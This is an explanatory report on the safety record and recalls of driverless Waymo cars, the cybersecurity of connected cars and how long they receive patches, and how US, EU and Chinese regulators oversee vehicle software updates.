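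The best independent check is IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, and judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers'. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own analysis.

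The results vary more by city. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer crashes than for human drivers, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. These figures are not directly comparable, because IIHS includes crashes that only damaged property and Waymo adjusts for driving more in the busiest districts. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. It concluded that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. The evidence for Waymo therefore does not show that other driverless cars are equally safe.

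### Too few deaths to compare

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. At the national rate used by RAND, 270 million miles of human driving would involve about three deaths. Waymo's cars had been in at least two fatal crashes by the end of 2025. In one, a speeding car hit stopped traffic in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. In the other, a motorcyclist died after running into the back of a Waymo in Tempe. Neither crash suggests that Waymo's software drives dangerously, but the numbers are too small to show that it saves lives.

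Counting serious injuries and deaths together gives a clearer comparison. Waymo's figures imply about three such crashes, compared with 50 for human drivers. Allowing for chance, the true reduction is probably between 82% and 99%. A system that prevents so many serious injuries probably also prevents deaths, but the two can have different causes. High speed accounts for many deaths, and Waymo's comparison covers only city streets.

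If Waymo's true death rate were half the RAND figure, the company would need to drive roughly 1.9 billion miles to have a four-in-five chance of showing that its rate was lower. That would take about nine years at its mid-2026 pace, or about two if the fleet were five times larger. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, is right to call the question open for deaths, but the IIHS study published six months later makes that position hard to defend for injuries on city streets.

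### The school-bus recalls

In the United States, drivers usually have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's software is also designed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, and after that the software could determine that a car stopped for a school bus was in the way and drive it on past the stop arm.

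Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the release went into wide use. Engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October a safety committee approved a special update, and all the cars had it by 17 November. In December Waymo decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The monitoring worked well, but the testing before release did not. The feature for keeping out of a bus's way had existed for some time without causing this problem, so engineers who reviewed only the parts they had changed could have missed the fault. Crash statistics would not have exposed it either, because there were no crashes. An indicator for school buses was more useful for finding it than millions of collision-free miles. Waymo kept its cars on the road for more than five weeks between the first case and the decision to send a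 repair.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's school district recorded five more school bus incidents in November, after Waymo had announced software updates, although the company believed its cars now handled school buses better than people do.

At least one later case had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. Its software then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that five other vehicles, all with human drivers, also passed the bus. A safety case for a driverless car has to cover the people who advise it as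 well as its software.

In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The repair may still have helped, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period since then has been much longer and the fleet has driven more each week. A fair test would divide the incidents by the number of school buses the cars met in each period. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on NHTSA's filing, notes that the total number of incidents is hidden and includes Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March.

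### Floods and closed motorways

Three other recalls in 2026 concerned unusual road conditions. In one, in May, Waymo reported that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes only an interim remedy. In another, in June, Waymo recalled thousands of cars after some had driven past ramp-closure signs into motorway roadworks (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

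The roadworks problem returned when Waymo's cars entered closed motorway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. A day later, one drove onto the shoulder to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic. California banned Waymo from the state's motorways from 11 November, and the company then stopped using motorways nationwide. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the resulting recall covers 4,488 vehicles and has no final remedy. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries.

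Waymo's record of 270 million miles was of little use in judging this danger, because the company's comparison leaves out motorways, where its cars had driven too few miles to be included. But Waymo could respond quickly, since it owns every car and can keep the whole fleet off a type of road. A carmaker in the same position would have to take away a function its customers had paid for.

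## How exposed are connected cars to attack, and how long are they supported?

Security researchers have shown several times that an outsider can remotely unlock, start or even stop a car. No remote attack by criminals on a moving car has been publicly confirmed, and criminals who exploit a car's electronics mostly do so to steal it. The danger will probably grow as connected cars age, because they stay in use much longer than phones and few makers say when they will stop issuing security patches.

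### The ways in

An attacker can reach a connected car through the maker's servers and phone app, the telematics unit, the entertainment system or the update channel. In *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits*, Wang, Ning and colleagues (2026) describe eight contests they ran in China, in which teams tried to break into 48 cars from 19 makers. Each team then had to repeat its attack on a second car of the same model, to which it had no legitimate access. The contests and reports from other researchers produced 649 confirmed flaws.

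The makers' servers accounted for 38% of the flaws. When an owner taps "unlock" in the app, the request goes to a server, which passes the command to the car. Anyone who takes over the owner's account, or the server itself, can send the same command. Cars connected to an average of about five such cloud services, which makers set up to different standards.

Another 32% were in the entertainment system, which accepts data from phones, Wi-Fi and USB sticks and often contains outdated software. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker could start with a hacked music player, which is harmless in itself, and work towards functions such as collision avoidance, especially if both run on the same computer. The partitions and gateways that stop a faulty music player from affecting the brakes also obstruct an attacker, if engineers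 have configured them well.

The telematics unit is exposed through the mobile network. *Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars* (Bitsikas, Veara and Ranganathan, 2025) found that a fake base station could capture the connection of a Tesla Model 3 or Cybertruck. An attacker could also send the car text messages without the driver noticing.

The update channel could give an attacker the most control, because the car will install any update it accepts as genuine. *Connected and Exposed* (2025) lists compromised update servers and forged updates among the possible routes of attack.

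Every car of a brand may take commands from the same server, so an attacker who breaks into it could reach them all, while a thief working by hand has to break into cars one at a time. Wang and colleagues rated nine of the 649 flaws in their study as critical, mainly because each affected a whole brand or model, or more than 300,000 cars.

Their other ratings are harder to interpret. They judged that 38% of the flaws could lead to "control hijacking", which they define as control over critical functions such as steering or braking. Yet they linked only 1.5%, or ten flaws, to driving accidents. A flaw that gave an attacker control of the brakes could cause a crash, so the 38% probably includes many flaws that would be only a first step toward such control.

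### From the Jeep to the web portal

In July 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep Cherokee that a *Wired* journalist was driving, with his consent, on a motorway in St Louis. Working from a house miles away, they got in through the entertainment system's mobile connection. They turned up the radio and the fan, then cut the drive power while there were drivers behind him who had not agreed to take part. Later, in a car park, they disabled the brakes at low speed.

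Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles, as Öz (2026) recounts in *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*. The company could not repair them over the air, so it mailed USB sticks to owners. The mobile operator, Sprint, also blocked the attackers' route through its network, which protected even cars whose owners never used the stick.

More recent demonstrations have needed no knowledge of the car's internal electronics. In June 2024 Sam Curry and three other researchers found weaknesses in Kia's websites that let them use a car's number plate to locate, unlock and start it, and to see the owner's personal details. Most Kias built since about 2014 were affected. Kia fixed the weaknesses before the researchers published their findings that September.

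In November 2024 Curry and Shubham Shah got into a website for Subaru's employees. The site let them send similar remote commands and see a year of precise location history for cars in the United States, Canada and Japan. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day, and the researchers published it in January 2025. Authorised employees could still look up where customers had been after the fix.

The two researchers carried out a similar attack in 2026. *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the login servers of two unnamed car brands still accepted the administrator password that came with the software. The researchers took over a test account, then unlocked and started the car with its owner present. Both makers fixed the problem about two hours after hearing of it, and no car needed an update.

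The researchers did not show that they could control the steering or brakes in these cases. But a stranger who can find a parked car and open it is a serious danger to someone hiding from a violent partner, and a thief could use the same commands.

Reported flaws also show this shift towards online services. Öz describes a Swedish study in which Srijita Basu and colleagues examined 413 automotive software flaws reported between January 2022 and September 2024. Apps and other external software accounted for 36.2%, the largest share. The real share may be higher, because companies often repair flaws in their own servers without entering them in a public database.

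### What criminals have done

Car thieves have used radio equipment for years. In a relay attack, one thief stands near the house to pick up the signal of a key inside, and another passes it on to the car, which unlocks as if the key were beside it. Sghaier and colleagues mention a 2022 case in which thieves connected a device disguised as a JBL speaker to the internal network of a Toyota RAV4. A CAN network typically accepts messages from any device connected to it, so the car accepted the device's false messages. Both methods require someone to be at the car, as does exploiting the flaw described in *2 million cars at risk of sneaky Bluetooth hack that unlocks doors* (DeGeurin, 2026).

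The best-known recent wave of American car thefts required no hacking. Hyundai and Kia had sold millions of cars without an immobiliser, the device that stops the engine from starting without the right key, and videos on social media showed how to steal them. By February 2023 NHTSA knew of 14 crashes and eight deaths connected with the thefts. The companies then offered free anti-theft software as part of the remedy.

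A few criminals have disabled cars remotely. In 2010 a former employee of a car dealer in Austin, Texas, used a colleague's login to strand more than 100 customers. The dealer had fitted their cars with devices that could keep a car from starting if the customer missed a payment. The devices could not stop a car that was already running.

In 2019 a hacker told the website Motherboard that he had broken into thousands of accounts for two vehicle-tracking apps. He said he could switch off the engines of some cars while they were moving slowly, but had not done so. In 2022 attackers ordered dozens of taxis to the same street in Moscow, causing a traffic jam, though the drivers kept control of their cars.

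An attack on a single car might escape notice, because crash investigators seldom look for one, but a large attack would be hard to hide. Öz reports that the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used includes only 17 automotive flaws from the period of the Swedish study. Most criminals want money, and stealing a car or a customer database pays better than causing a crash. The lack of attacks so far is less reassuring about hostile states, which might have other aims.

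McManus (2026) reports in *Hackers podem tomar o controle do seu carro com um ataque cibernético?* that most security engineers in the British car industry expect cars to become more vulnerable within three years.

### Why a safe car can be insecure

Many safety mechanisms work because accidental faults are independent and random. Suppose a car has two accelerator pedal sensors, and each fails dangerously on one trip in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both sensors will fail on about one trip in 100 million. But an attacker who controls the messages from both sensors can falsify them together on any trip.

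Checksums have the same weakness. A 16-bit checksum misses only about one in 65,536 randomly corrupted messages, but an attacker who knows the formula can calculate the right checksum for any false message. To stop this, the sender has to authenticate the message with a secret key.

Help Net Security reports that many carmakers give safety and security to the same team and fund both from the safety budget. Security then tends to lose when the two compete. Companies also often treat the legal minimum as enough because no mass attack has happened yet.

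### How carmakers defend their cars

ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard published in 2021, starts from a threat analysis. Engineers list what an attacker might want, such as the unlock command or the owner's location, and trace how someone could get it. They rate the possible harm to safety, money, the car's operation and privacy. They also rate how feasible each attack is, for example by the time, skill, equipment and inside knowledge it requires. The two ratings together give the risk, which the company can remove, reduce, share or accept.

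For example, a stranger could start a car through its owner's account and steal it, which would be a costly loss. That risk might be acceptable if the attack took a team of experts six months, but clearly not if the server still had its default password. The feasibility rating can change overnight when someone publishes a method of attack, whereas the share of driving time a car spends in heavy rain hardly changes from year to year. Engineers therefore have to repeat the analysis for as long as the car is in use.

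UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity a legal requirement for carmakers in Europe and other places that apply it. In the European Union, it has covered new vehicle types since July 2022 and all new cars since July 2024. The maker must run a cybersecurity management system that covers development, production and the years after sale. An authority assesses the system and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. Without a certificate, the maker can't get a new vehicle type approved. The maker must also monitor for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year.

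Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan and the 718 sports cars in the EU in 2024 because their older electronics did not meet the regulation. But the regulation does little for cars already on the road, and certifying a company's process doesn't guarantee that every employee follows the process. Wang and colleagues found 75 cases of weak passwords, and some cars still contained flaws that software developers had fixed in 2017.

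*zk-ScalHard* (Tangade, Pambhar and colleagues, 2026) describes Uptane, a widely used design for signed updates. It uses separate servers to store the signed software and to decide which version each car should install, so an attacker who breaks into one can't easily send malicious software to the fleet. The car must also refuse old versions with known security flaws, even though the maker signed them. This makes it harder to return to earlier software after a bad update, so engineers have to decide in advance which versions remain acceptable.

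Wang and colleagues paid out more than $340,000 in bug bounties, or roughly $520 for each confirmed flaw. Repairing even a few thousand cars at a dealer costs more than that total. However, bounties draw attention to whatever outsiders can easily test, and more people know how to examine a website than a brake control unit.

### The US rule on Chinese and Russian technology

All these defences depend on the maker being trustworthy. The US government is unwilling to rely on that for companies linked to China or Russia, and in January 2025 the Commerce Department published a rule against importing or selling connected cars that contain certain hardware or software from those countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that the legal authority for the rule covers technology that poses an undue risk of sabotage or of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure, as well as other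 threats to national security.

The software ban starts with model year 2027 cars and the hardware ban with model year 2030, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026). The bans also affect companies with significant Chinese ownership. Volvo Cars, mostly owned by the Chinese group Geely, needed and received a special authorisation. Ford applied for one for the Lincoln Nautilus because workers in China install the car's American software. Yu (2026) reports in *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* that a proposed law would add ownership thresholds, which could affect carmakers based outside China.

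Officials' two main reasons are the data that cars collect and the possibility that a foreign government could order a maker to disable its cars. There is good evidence that makers can disable vehicles remotely. In 2022, after Russian troops took farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in Ukraine, someone locked the machines remotely. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport operator, tested a Chinese Yutong bus inside a mine to shut out radio signals. It found that the maker had remote access to the bus, including its battery and power supply, for updates and diagnostics, and could in theory stop it.

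No public evidence, including these two cases, shows that a Chinese company has disabled vehicles abroad or planned to. Ruter's finding would apply to many makers that can update a vehicle's drive system, whatever their country. The rule is a precaution against an event that may never happen but could be very serious, because a fleet that stopped all at once would also block ambulances.

The rule also leaves gaps. Thompson Hine's *BIS publishes final rule prohibiting the sale and importation of connected vehicles* (2025) notes that it excludes vehicles over 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes), which would include a city bus like the one in Oslo. The department said it would deal with commercial vehicles separately. A foreign intelligence service could also break into the servers of an American, Japanese or Korean carmaker, as Curry and his colleagues did using a lot of skill and little more than a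 web browser.

### Faster discovery of flaws

AI tools now let both attackers and defenders find software flaws much faster than human reviewers could alone. Tangade and colleagues write that the "zero-day vulnerability window", roughly the time defenders have before attackers exploit a flaw, is shrinking from an average of 771 days to less than 60 minutes. That figure is a poor forecast for cars, because attackers are less interested in them than in office networks and often need a real vehicle to test an attack. But a shrinking window still matters for cars, because carmakers are used to taking weeks or months to fix a flaw.

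Cars also contain a lot of software that other industries use. Basu and colleagues scanned 20 open-source projects used in cars or in developing their software and found 827 vulnerable libraries (ready-made code that programmers build into their own work). An AI tool that finds a flaw in one such library may expose several car brands at once, even if nobody was looking for flaws in cars.

Attackers can compare a patch with the old version to find the flaw it fixes, which puts cars that have not yet received the patch in more danger. Volvo's brake repair reached about nine in ten cars within a month. That was fast for a recall, but it might be too slow for a security hole under active attack, because about one car in ten would still be vulnerable after a month.

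Makers can't safely release patches with less testing, as the Jeep update of October 2025 showed. Keeping security repairs small and separate from other changes would leave engineers less to test. Makers can also run the same AI tools on their own source code, which most attackers don't have, before a car goes on sale. New cars may therefore become harder to attack while older ones become easier, because nobody is repairing the flaws that the tools find in them.

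### Cars outlast their support

The average car on the road is 12.8 years old in the United States and about 12 in the European Union. Many will last well beyond that, since these averages include only cars still in use.

Few carmakers publish an end date for security patches. They more often state how long the car's mobile connection or a particular service will last, whereas the main phone makers give a period for updates:

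| Product | Stated period |
|---|---|
| Main Google and Samsung phones | Seven years of software and security updates |
| Tesla cars ordered since July 2022 | Eight years of basic mobile connection |
| Some recent Toyotas | Up to ten years of emergency-call service |

A maker may keep patching a car after these periods, for example over the owner's Wi-Fi, or stop earlier without telling anyone. A buyer comparing two used cars can't easily find out which one will still get security patches in five years.

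The American carmaker Fisker went bankrupt in June 2024, about a year after it began delivering its electric SUV, the Ocean. NHTSA was investigating complaints that the car's braking could weaken, that it could roll away and that its doors might not open. A leasing company agreed to buy about 3,000 unsold Oceans, then learned that Fisker could not move the cars to a new server as planned, and paid extra to keep the existing cloud service running.

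Fisker also told owners they would have to pay for labour on recall repairs, but reversed this after the US Justice Department objected. Owners formed an association to find parts and keep the software working, though volunteers can't easily replace a department that tests brake software.

### Which losses affect safety?

Owners can lose functions even if the carmaker is financially sound. When the American operator AT&T switched off its 3G network in February 2022, some older cars lost the ability to call for help after a crash. Some carmakers offered a new modem or a software update, while others let the service end. Europe has a similar problem with its compulsory emergency-call system, which was designed for 2G and 3G networks. New vehicle types have had to use 4G or 5G since January 2026, but millions of older cars still depend on the 2G and 3G networks, which operators are starting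 to close.

In April 2024, Nissan shut down the phone app for early Leaf electric cars in Britain. Owners could no longer warm the car or check its charge remotely, which was inconvenient but posed little danger.

| What the owner loses | Effect on safety |
|---|---|
| Automatic call after a crash | Help may arrive later, or not at all if nobody sees the crash |
| Recall repairs | A known defect stays in the car |
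| Security patches | Little at first, but the risk grows as people find more flaws |
| Remote heating, charging and music | Little or none |

An owner whose car no longer gets patches could disconnect the modem, which closes the main remote routes into the car. But this may also disable the emergency call, so the owner has to weigh the risk of an unlikely attack against the risk of a slower rescue. Makers could reduce this conflict by keeping the emergency call separate from the rest of the car's connection.

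Subscriptions can remove the same functions much sooner. In February 2023 a thief in Illinois drove off in a Volkswagen with a two-year-old boy inside. The sheriff's office asked Volkswagen's tracking service to locate the car, but the free trial had expired and the operator refused until someone paid $150. The boy was found safe. Volkswagen blamed a supplier for breaking its rules on emergencies and later made the emergency services free for five years on many models.

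Someone could die if a crash-call service lapses, and an owner short of money is more likely to let it lapse. Losing a subscription to hands-free driving is a smaller concern, because the insurers' studies found no convincing evidence that such systems prevent crashes.

### Is there a duty to keep patching?

US recall law requires carmakers to fix a security flaw for free if it amounts to a safety defect, as with the Jeep in 2015. This duty ends 15 years after the car's first sale. A flaw that exposes only the owner's location would probably not count as a safety defect, so a carmaker could leave it unfixed without breaking this law.

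UN Regulation No. 155 requires makers to deal with threats to their cars within a "reasonable timeframe", but sets no minimum number of years of support. ISO/SAE 21434 requires a procedure for telling customers when security support ends, but lets the company choose the date. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will normally require at least five years of security updates for products such as smart televisions, but it excludes cars because cars have their own rules.

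Under US law, a bankrupt carmaker is still responsible for recalls. But authorities can't make a company with no engineers write a patch, and perhaps no one else has the source code or the signing keys. A carmaker could deposit both with a trustee, who would release them if it failed. The trustee would have to guard them closely, since anyone who stole the keys could send any software to every car that accepts them.

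## What can regulators in the United States, Europe and China prevent?

Authorities in Europe and China can refuse some software changes before they reach a car. The US regulator usually learns of a dangerous change from crashes and complaints, though it can then order a recall of every affected car. In all three places the carmaker first judges whether a change matters for safety, so European and Chinese authorities may never hear about an update they could have refused. There is little evidence on which system leads to safer software.

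### A half-second change in braking

Suppose a car's driver assistance sometimes brakes for shadows on the road. Its maker writes an update that waits half a second longer before braking for a stationary object, which gives the software more camera images to check. At 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, the car covers another 15 metres in that time. To stop from speed v within distance d, it needs a deceleration of

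a = v² / (2d)

With 112.5 metres to a queue of traffic, the car must brake at 4 metres per second squared to stop in time. After the update, it has only 97.5 metres left and must brake at 4.6. Tyres can manage that on a dry road, but on a slippery road that allows no more than 4, the car would hit the queue at about 39 km/h.

The update might still prevent more crashes than it causes, because a car that brakes for no reason can be hit from behind. The American, European and Chinese regulatory systems differ in who can question the carmaker's judgement and when.

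| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hear of the update before release? | Nobody, unless it repairs a safety defect | The approval authority, if the update affects an approved system | The industry ministry |
| Who can refuse it in advance? | Nobody | The approval authority | The ministry, if the update changes what it approved |
| What can happen after a serious fault? | Investigation, recall, lawsuits | Recall, fines, loss of approval | Recall, penalties, suspension of updates or sales |

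### The United States acts afterwards

NHTSA writes its federal standards as tests with a clear pass or fail. The maker certifies that its cars would pass, and the agency later obtains some cars and checks whether they do. In the 2025 speech *Center for Automotive Research Management Briefing Seminars*, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison contrasted this with countries where companies can't introduce a technology until regulators have set rules for it.

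The federal brake standard shows how little such a test can reveal about software. In its basic test, a driver presses the pedal at speed V, in km/h, and the car must stop within a distance S, in metres:

S ≤ 0.10V + 0.0060V²

From 100 km/h, the limit is 70 metres. The half-second update would not change the result, because a person starts the braking in this test. A newer standard covers automatic emergency braking just before a collision, but not how driver assistance slows down in ordinary traffic. NHTSA has also moved to postpone that standard's deadline (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*).

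US law forbids carmakers from knowingly disabling equipment that a car needs to meet a safety standard. An update that switched off the brake warning lamp would break this rule, but one that added a half-second delay would not.

The maker's duty to tell NHTSA about an update depends on whether the update repairs a safety defect. If the maker decides that the false braking was a safety defect, the update becomes a recall remedy, and the maker must notify the agency, owners, purchasers, dealers and distributors. If the maker calls the update an improvement, it can release the update without telling the agency. NHTSA sometimes challenges this. In October 2021 it asked Tesla why the company had not filed a recall for an update that helped Autopilot recognise the lights of emergency vehicles.

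If the longer wait then causes crashes, NHTSA can learn of them from makers, which must report serious crashes in which driver assistance was on shortly before impact, and from owners, who can complain directly. The agency aims to finish a preliminary investigation within 120 days and a full engineering analysis in less than a year. According to Motor1, government auditors sampled 35 investigations from 2018 to 2021 and found that 33 had missed these targets.

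NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect, and the maker can contest the order in court. Most makers agree to a recall before NHTSA orders one. People injured in the meantime can sue, and meeting every federal standard does not protect the maker from liability. The threat of a lawsuit may make a company more careful before a release, but the jury in the Benavides case reached its verdict more than six years after the crash.

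### The recall summit

NHTSA is considering changes to how carmakers announce recalls. 网通社's *美国NHTSA推进车辆召回机制改革，将OTA升级作为提升修复率核心路径* (2026) describes RecallsNext, a meeting the agency held in November 2026. About 40% of owners give inconvenience as a main reason for not completing a recall repair. Morrison said that over-the-air repairs usually reach a high share of cars, and that NHTSA supervises these recalls like any other. But the agency is looking for more flexible ways to notify owners, and comments were due by 5 December.

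There is a good case for flexibility over recall notices. In 2024 Tesla repaired the tyre-pressure warning in about 700,000 cars with an over-the-air update before the formal notices went out. A letter asking those owners to arrange a repair would only have confused them. In the braking example, though, the owner still needs a clear warning about what changed, rather than a line in the release notes, even if the car has already installed the update. Otherwise, a driver who has learned when the car normally starts to slow down may wait too long before taking over.

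In 2012 Congress gave NHTSA the authority to change how carmakers notify owners of recalls, but NHTSA (2025) was still only a proposal. The agency is also offering states $1.5 million for recall work, which they can use to add recall information to registration renewals. *NHTSA funding could help truck owners catch safety recalls sooner* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) dates the offer to 5 November. Morrison said that notices from state motor-vehicle departments sometimes produce two to three times the repair rate of makers' notices alone. State notices could help most with older cars, which can't receive updates and whose makers may have lost track of the owners.

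### A smaller agency with a backlog

A regulator that acts after the fact needs staff to read complaints, analyse software and argue with carmakers. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that NHTSA's workforce fell 30%, from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026. Burnett's *NHTSA to shed over 25% of workforce under new Trump rules* reports a similar drop through financial incentives to leave. It also reports Morrison's assurance that the agency would not lose any capacity for oversight.

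NHTSA defended an earlier, smaller round of cuts by pointing out that the agency had grown by 30% under the previous administration, and a spokesman told Fortune (2025) in February 2025 that it was still considerably larger than four years before. That defence no longer works. If the agency grew by 30% to reach the 805 employees it had in fiscal 2024, it started with about 620, and it now has fewer than that.

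NHTSA was already slow before the cuts, both with the investigations in the audit and with its rules. Congress ordered 22 rules between 2012 and 2015, and by 2022 NHTSA had issued six, all of them late, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA’s Authorities and Rulemaking Process*. But resources do seem to matter. NHTSA (2024) reported completing 37 final rules in three years, and partly credited the extra money in a 2021 law. Congress has since cut the agency's budget for fiscal 2026 by more than the administration asked.

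Morrison estimates that a new federal standard takes about seven years on average. In that time, a carmaker that updates its software every month would release about 84 versions.

### Cars without a brake pedal

On 26 June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the requirement for a brake pedal in cars that no human will ever drive. These cars would still have to stop within the same distance as cars with pedals. According to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), testers would measure that distance from the moment the software sends the electronic braking command, whereas in a car with a pedal they measure it from the moment a foot applies force. The system that controls the brakes would have to be on board, so a maker could not rely solely on commands from outside the car.

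This is a sensible adaptation of a mechanical test, but it measures only how well a driverless car stops after the software signals it to brake. The software's hardest task is recognising when to brake, and a car that detected a queue of traffic half a second too late would still pass.

NHTSA acknowledges this gap. Its *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* states that the change ensures cars can physically stop when commanded, and that the agency is separately developing requirements for how they behave in traffic. In *National AV Safety Forum*, Morrison said that such a standard must settle what to measure, how to measure it and how safe is safe enough. He added that no government has yet written requirements objective enough for US law. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026)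 confirms that NHTSA had not proposed such a standard by June. If it took the usual seven years, a standard begun in 2026 would arrive in 2033.

For now, as Morrison said in *CES*, a speech at the Las Vegas technology show, "we don't have standards for automated driving system competency". A company may put a driverless car on the road if the car meets existing standards, although some states, including California, require their own permits.

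### The Cybercab investigation

Tesla tested the limits of this arrangement on 3 September 2026, when it began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a few Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified the cars as meeting all "applicable" federal standards, and the agency opened an investigation the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the investigation covers an estimated 1,000 cars and examines how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards did not apply.

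Tesla says the Cybercab is exempt from the rules on manual controls, according to *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (DaSilva, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with NHTSA's position. Morrison had said a year earlier that the agency would have to amend the brake standard before companies could deploy light vehicles without such controls. *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the agency says existing standards stay in force until it finishes revising them. NHTSA has not yet decided whether Tesla broke the law.

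Amazon's driverless-taxi company Zoox instead asked NHTSA to exempt a car without manual controls, and the agency approved the request in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). To grant an exemption, NHTSA must find that the car is at least as safe as one that meets the standards and that the exemption is in the public interest. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA quoted by Techdirt, thinks the Cybercab investigation probably shows that the agency is "super frustrated with Tesla".

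Asking permission can be risky, however. General Motors stopped work on its driverless Origin in 2024, partly because it did not know whether regulators would accept a car without manual controls, according to TTNews. If Tesla keeps its cars on the road without an exemption, other companies will have less reason to ask for one.

### Europe: approval of the car and of some updates

In the European Union, Tesla would have needed approval before carrying its first passenger. A carmaker applies to a national authority, such as Germany's KBA or the Netherlands' RDW, and an approved laboratory tests the car or watches the carmaker test it. Approval from one EU country is normally valid in all of them. Many of the technical rules are UN regulations, which Britain, Japan, South Korea and others also apply.

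The UN brake regulation for cars uses the same stopping-distance formula as the American one, so tests under it would not detect the half-second delay either. Two other regulations cover the update.

UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates. In the EU it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. It works in three stages:

1. An authority audits the maker's process for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years.
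2. The maker gives the software behind each approved system an identification number. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic socket and see which approval it belongs to.
3. Before each update, the maker assesses whether it affects an approved system, adds or enables a function that was not there at approval, or affects anything else the car needs to run safely. It records the answer and its reasons.

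If the update affects an approved system, the maker must notify the authority. The authority can accept that the old approval still covers the car, ask for new tests and extend the approval, or require a new approval. If the maker concludes that nothing relevant has changed, it can send the update without asking. The authority may inspect the records later, after the software has been installed in the cars.

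The regulation also requires the maker to tell the owner what an update is for and which functions will change. If an over-the-air update fails, the car must return to its previous software or be left in a safe state. European law is more specific on both points than American law, which has no general rule on how to install an update.

UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver assistance that steers and controls speed together. The car must check that the driver is paying attention and give stronger warnings if not. The maker must explain the system's limits to the authority, avoid describing the system misleadingly, and report on its performance after sale. The half-second delay would change how such a system responds to an obstacle, so the maker should report the change to the authority. An engineer who describes the same change as "improved filtering of camera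 data" might conclude that no report is needed.

The impact analysis is therefore as important here as it is under ISO 26262. European authorities can punish a maker that hides a change, but they have no independent list of everything in a software release. An honest mistake like Volvo's brake fault could get through an audited process if the engineers believed the brakes still performed as approved.

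If a fault appears after the release, the authority can demand a recall and restrict or withdraw the approval. The European Commission can order measures across the EU and fine the maker up to €30,000 per vehicle. Injured people can also sue, although European courts seldom award the punitive damages that made up most of the Benavides verdict.

### Rules for automated driving and AI

Type approval is difficult for functions that regulators did not foresee. European rules did not allow everything that Tesla's Full Self-Driving did, so Tesla applied through the Dutch authority under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle law. That article lets a country provisionally approve a new technology if it is at least as safe as the rules require. Other countries may then accept the approval or wait for an EU decision. European drivers were using the system by spring 2026, more than three years after Tesla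 opened it to all North American customers who had paid for it.

For cars that need no supervision, the UN has had a regulation on automated lane keeping since 2021, and the EU has approved fully driverless vehicles in small numbers since 2022. In January 2026, a working party endorsed the text of a broader UN regulation on automated driving and sent it to the UN's vehicle-rules forum for a vote in June. If adopted then, the regulation could not take effect before early 2027 under the forum's procedure.

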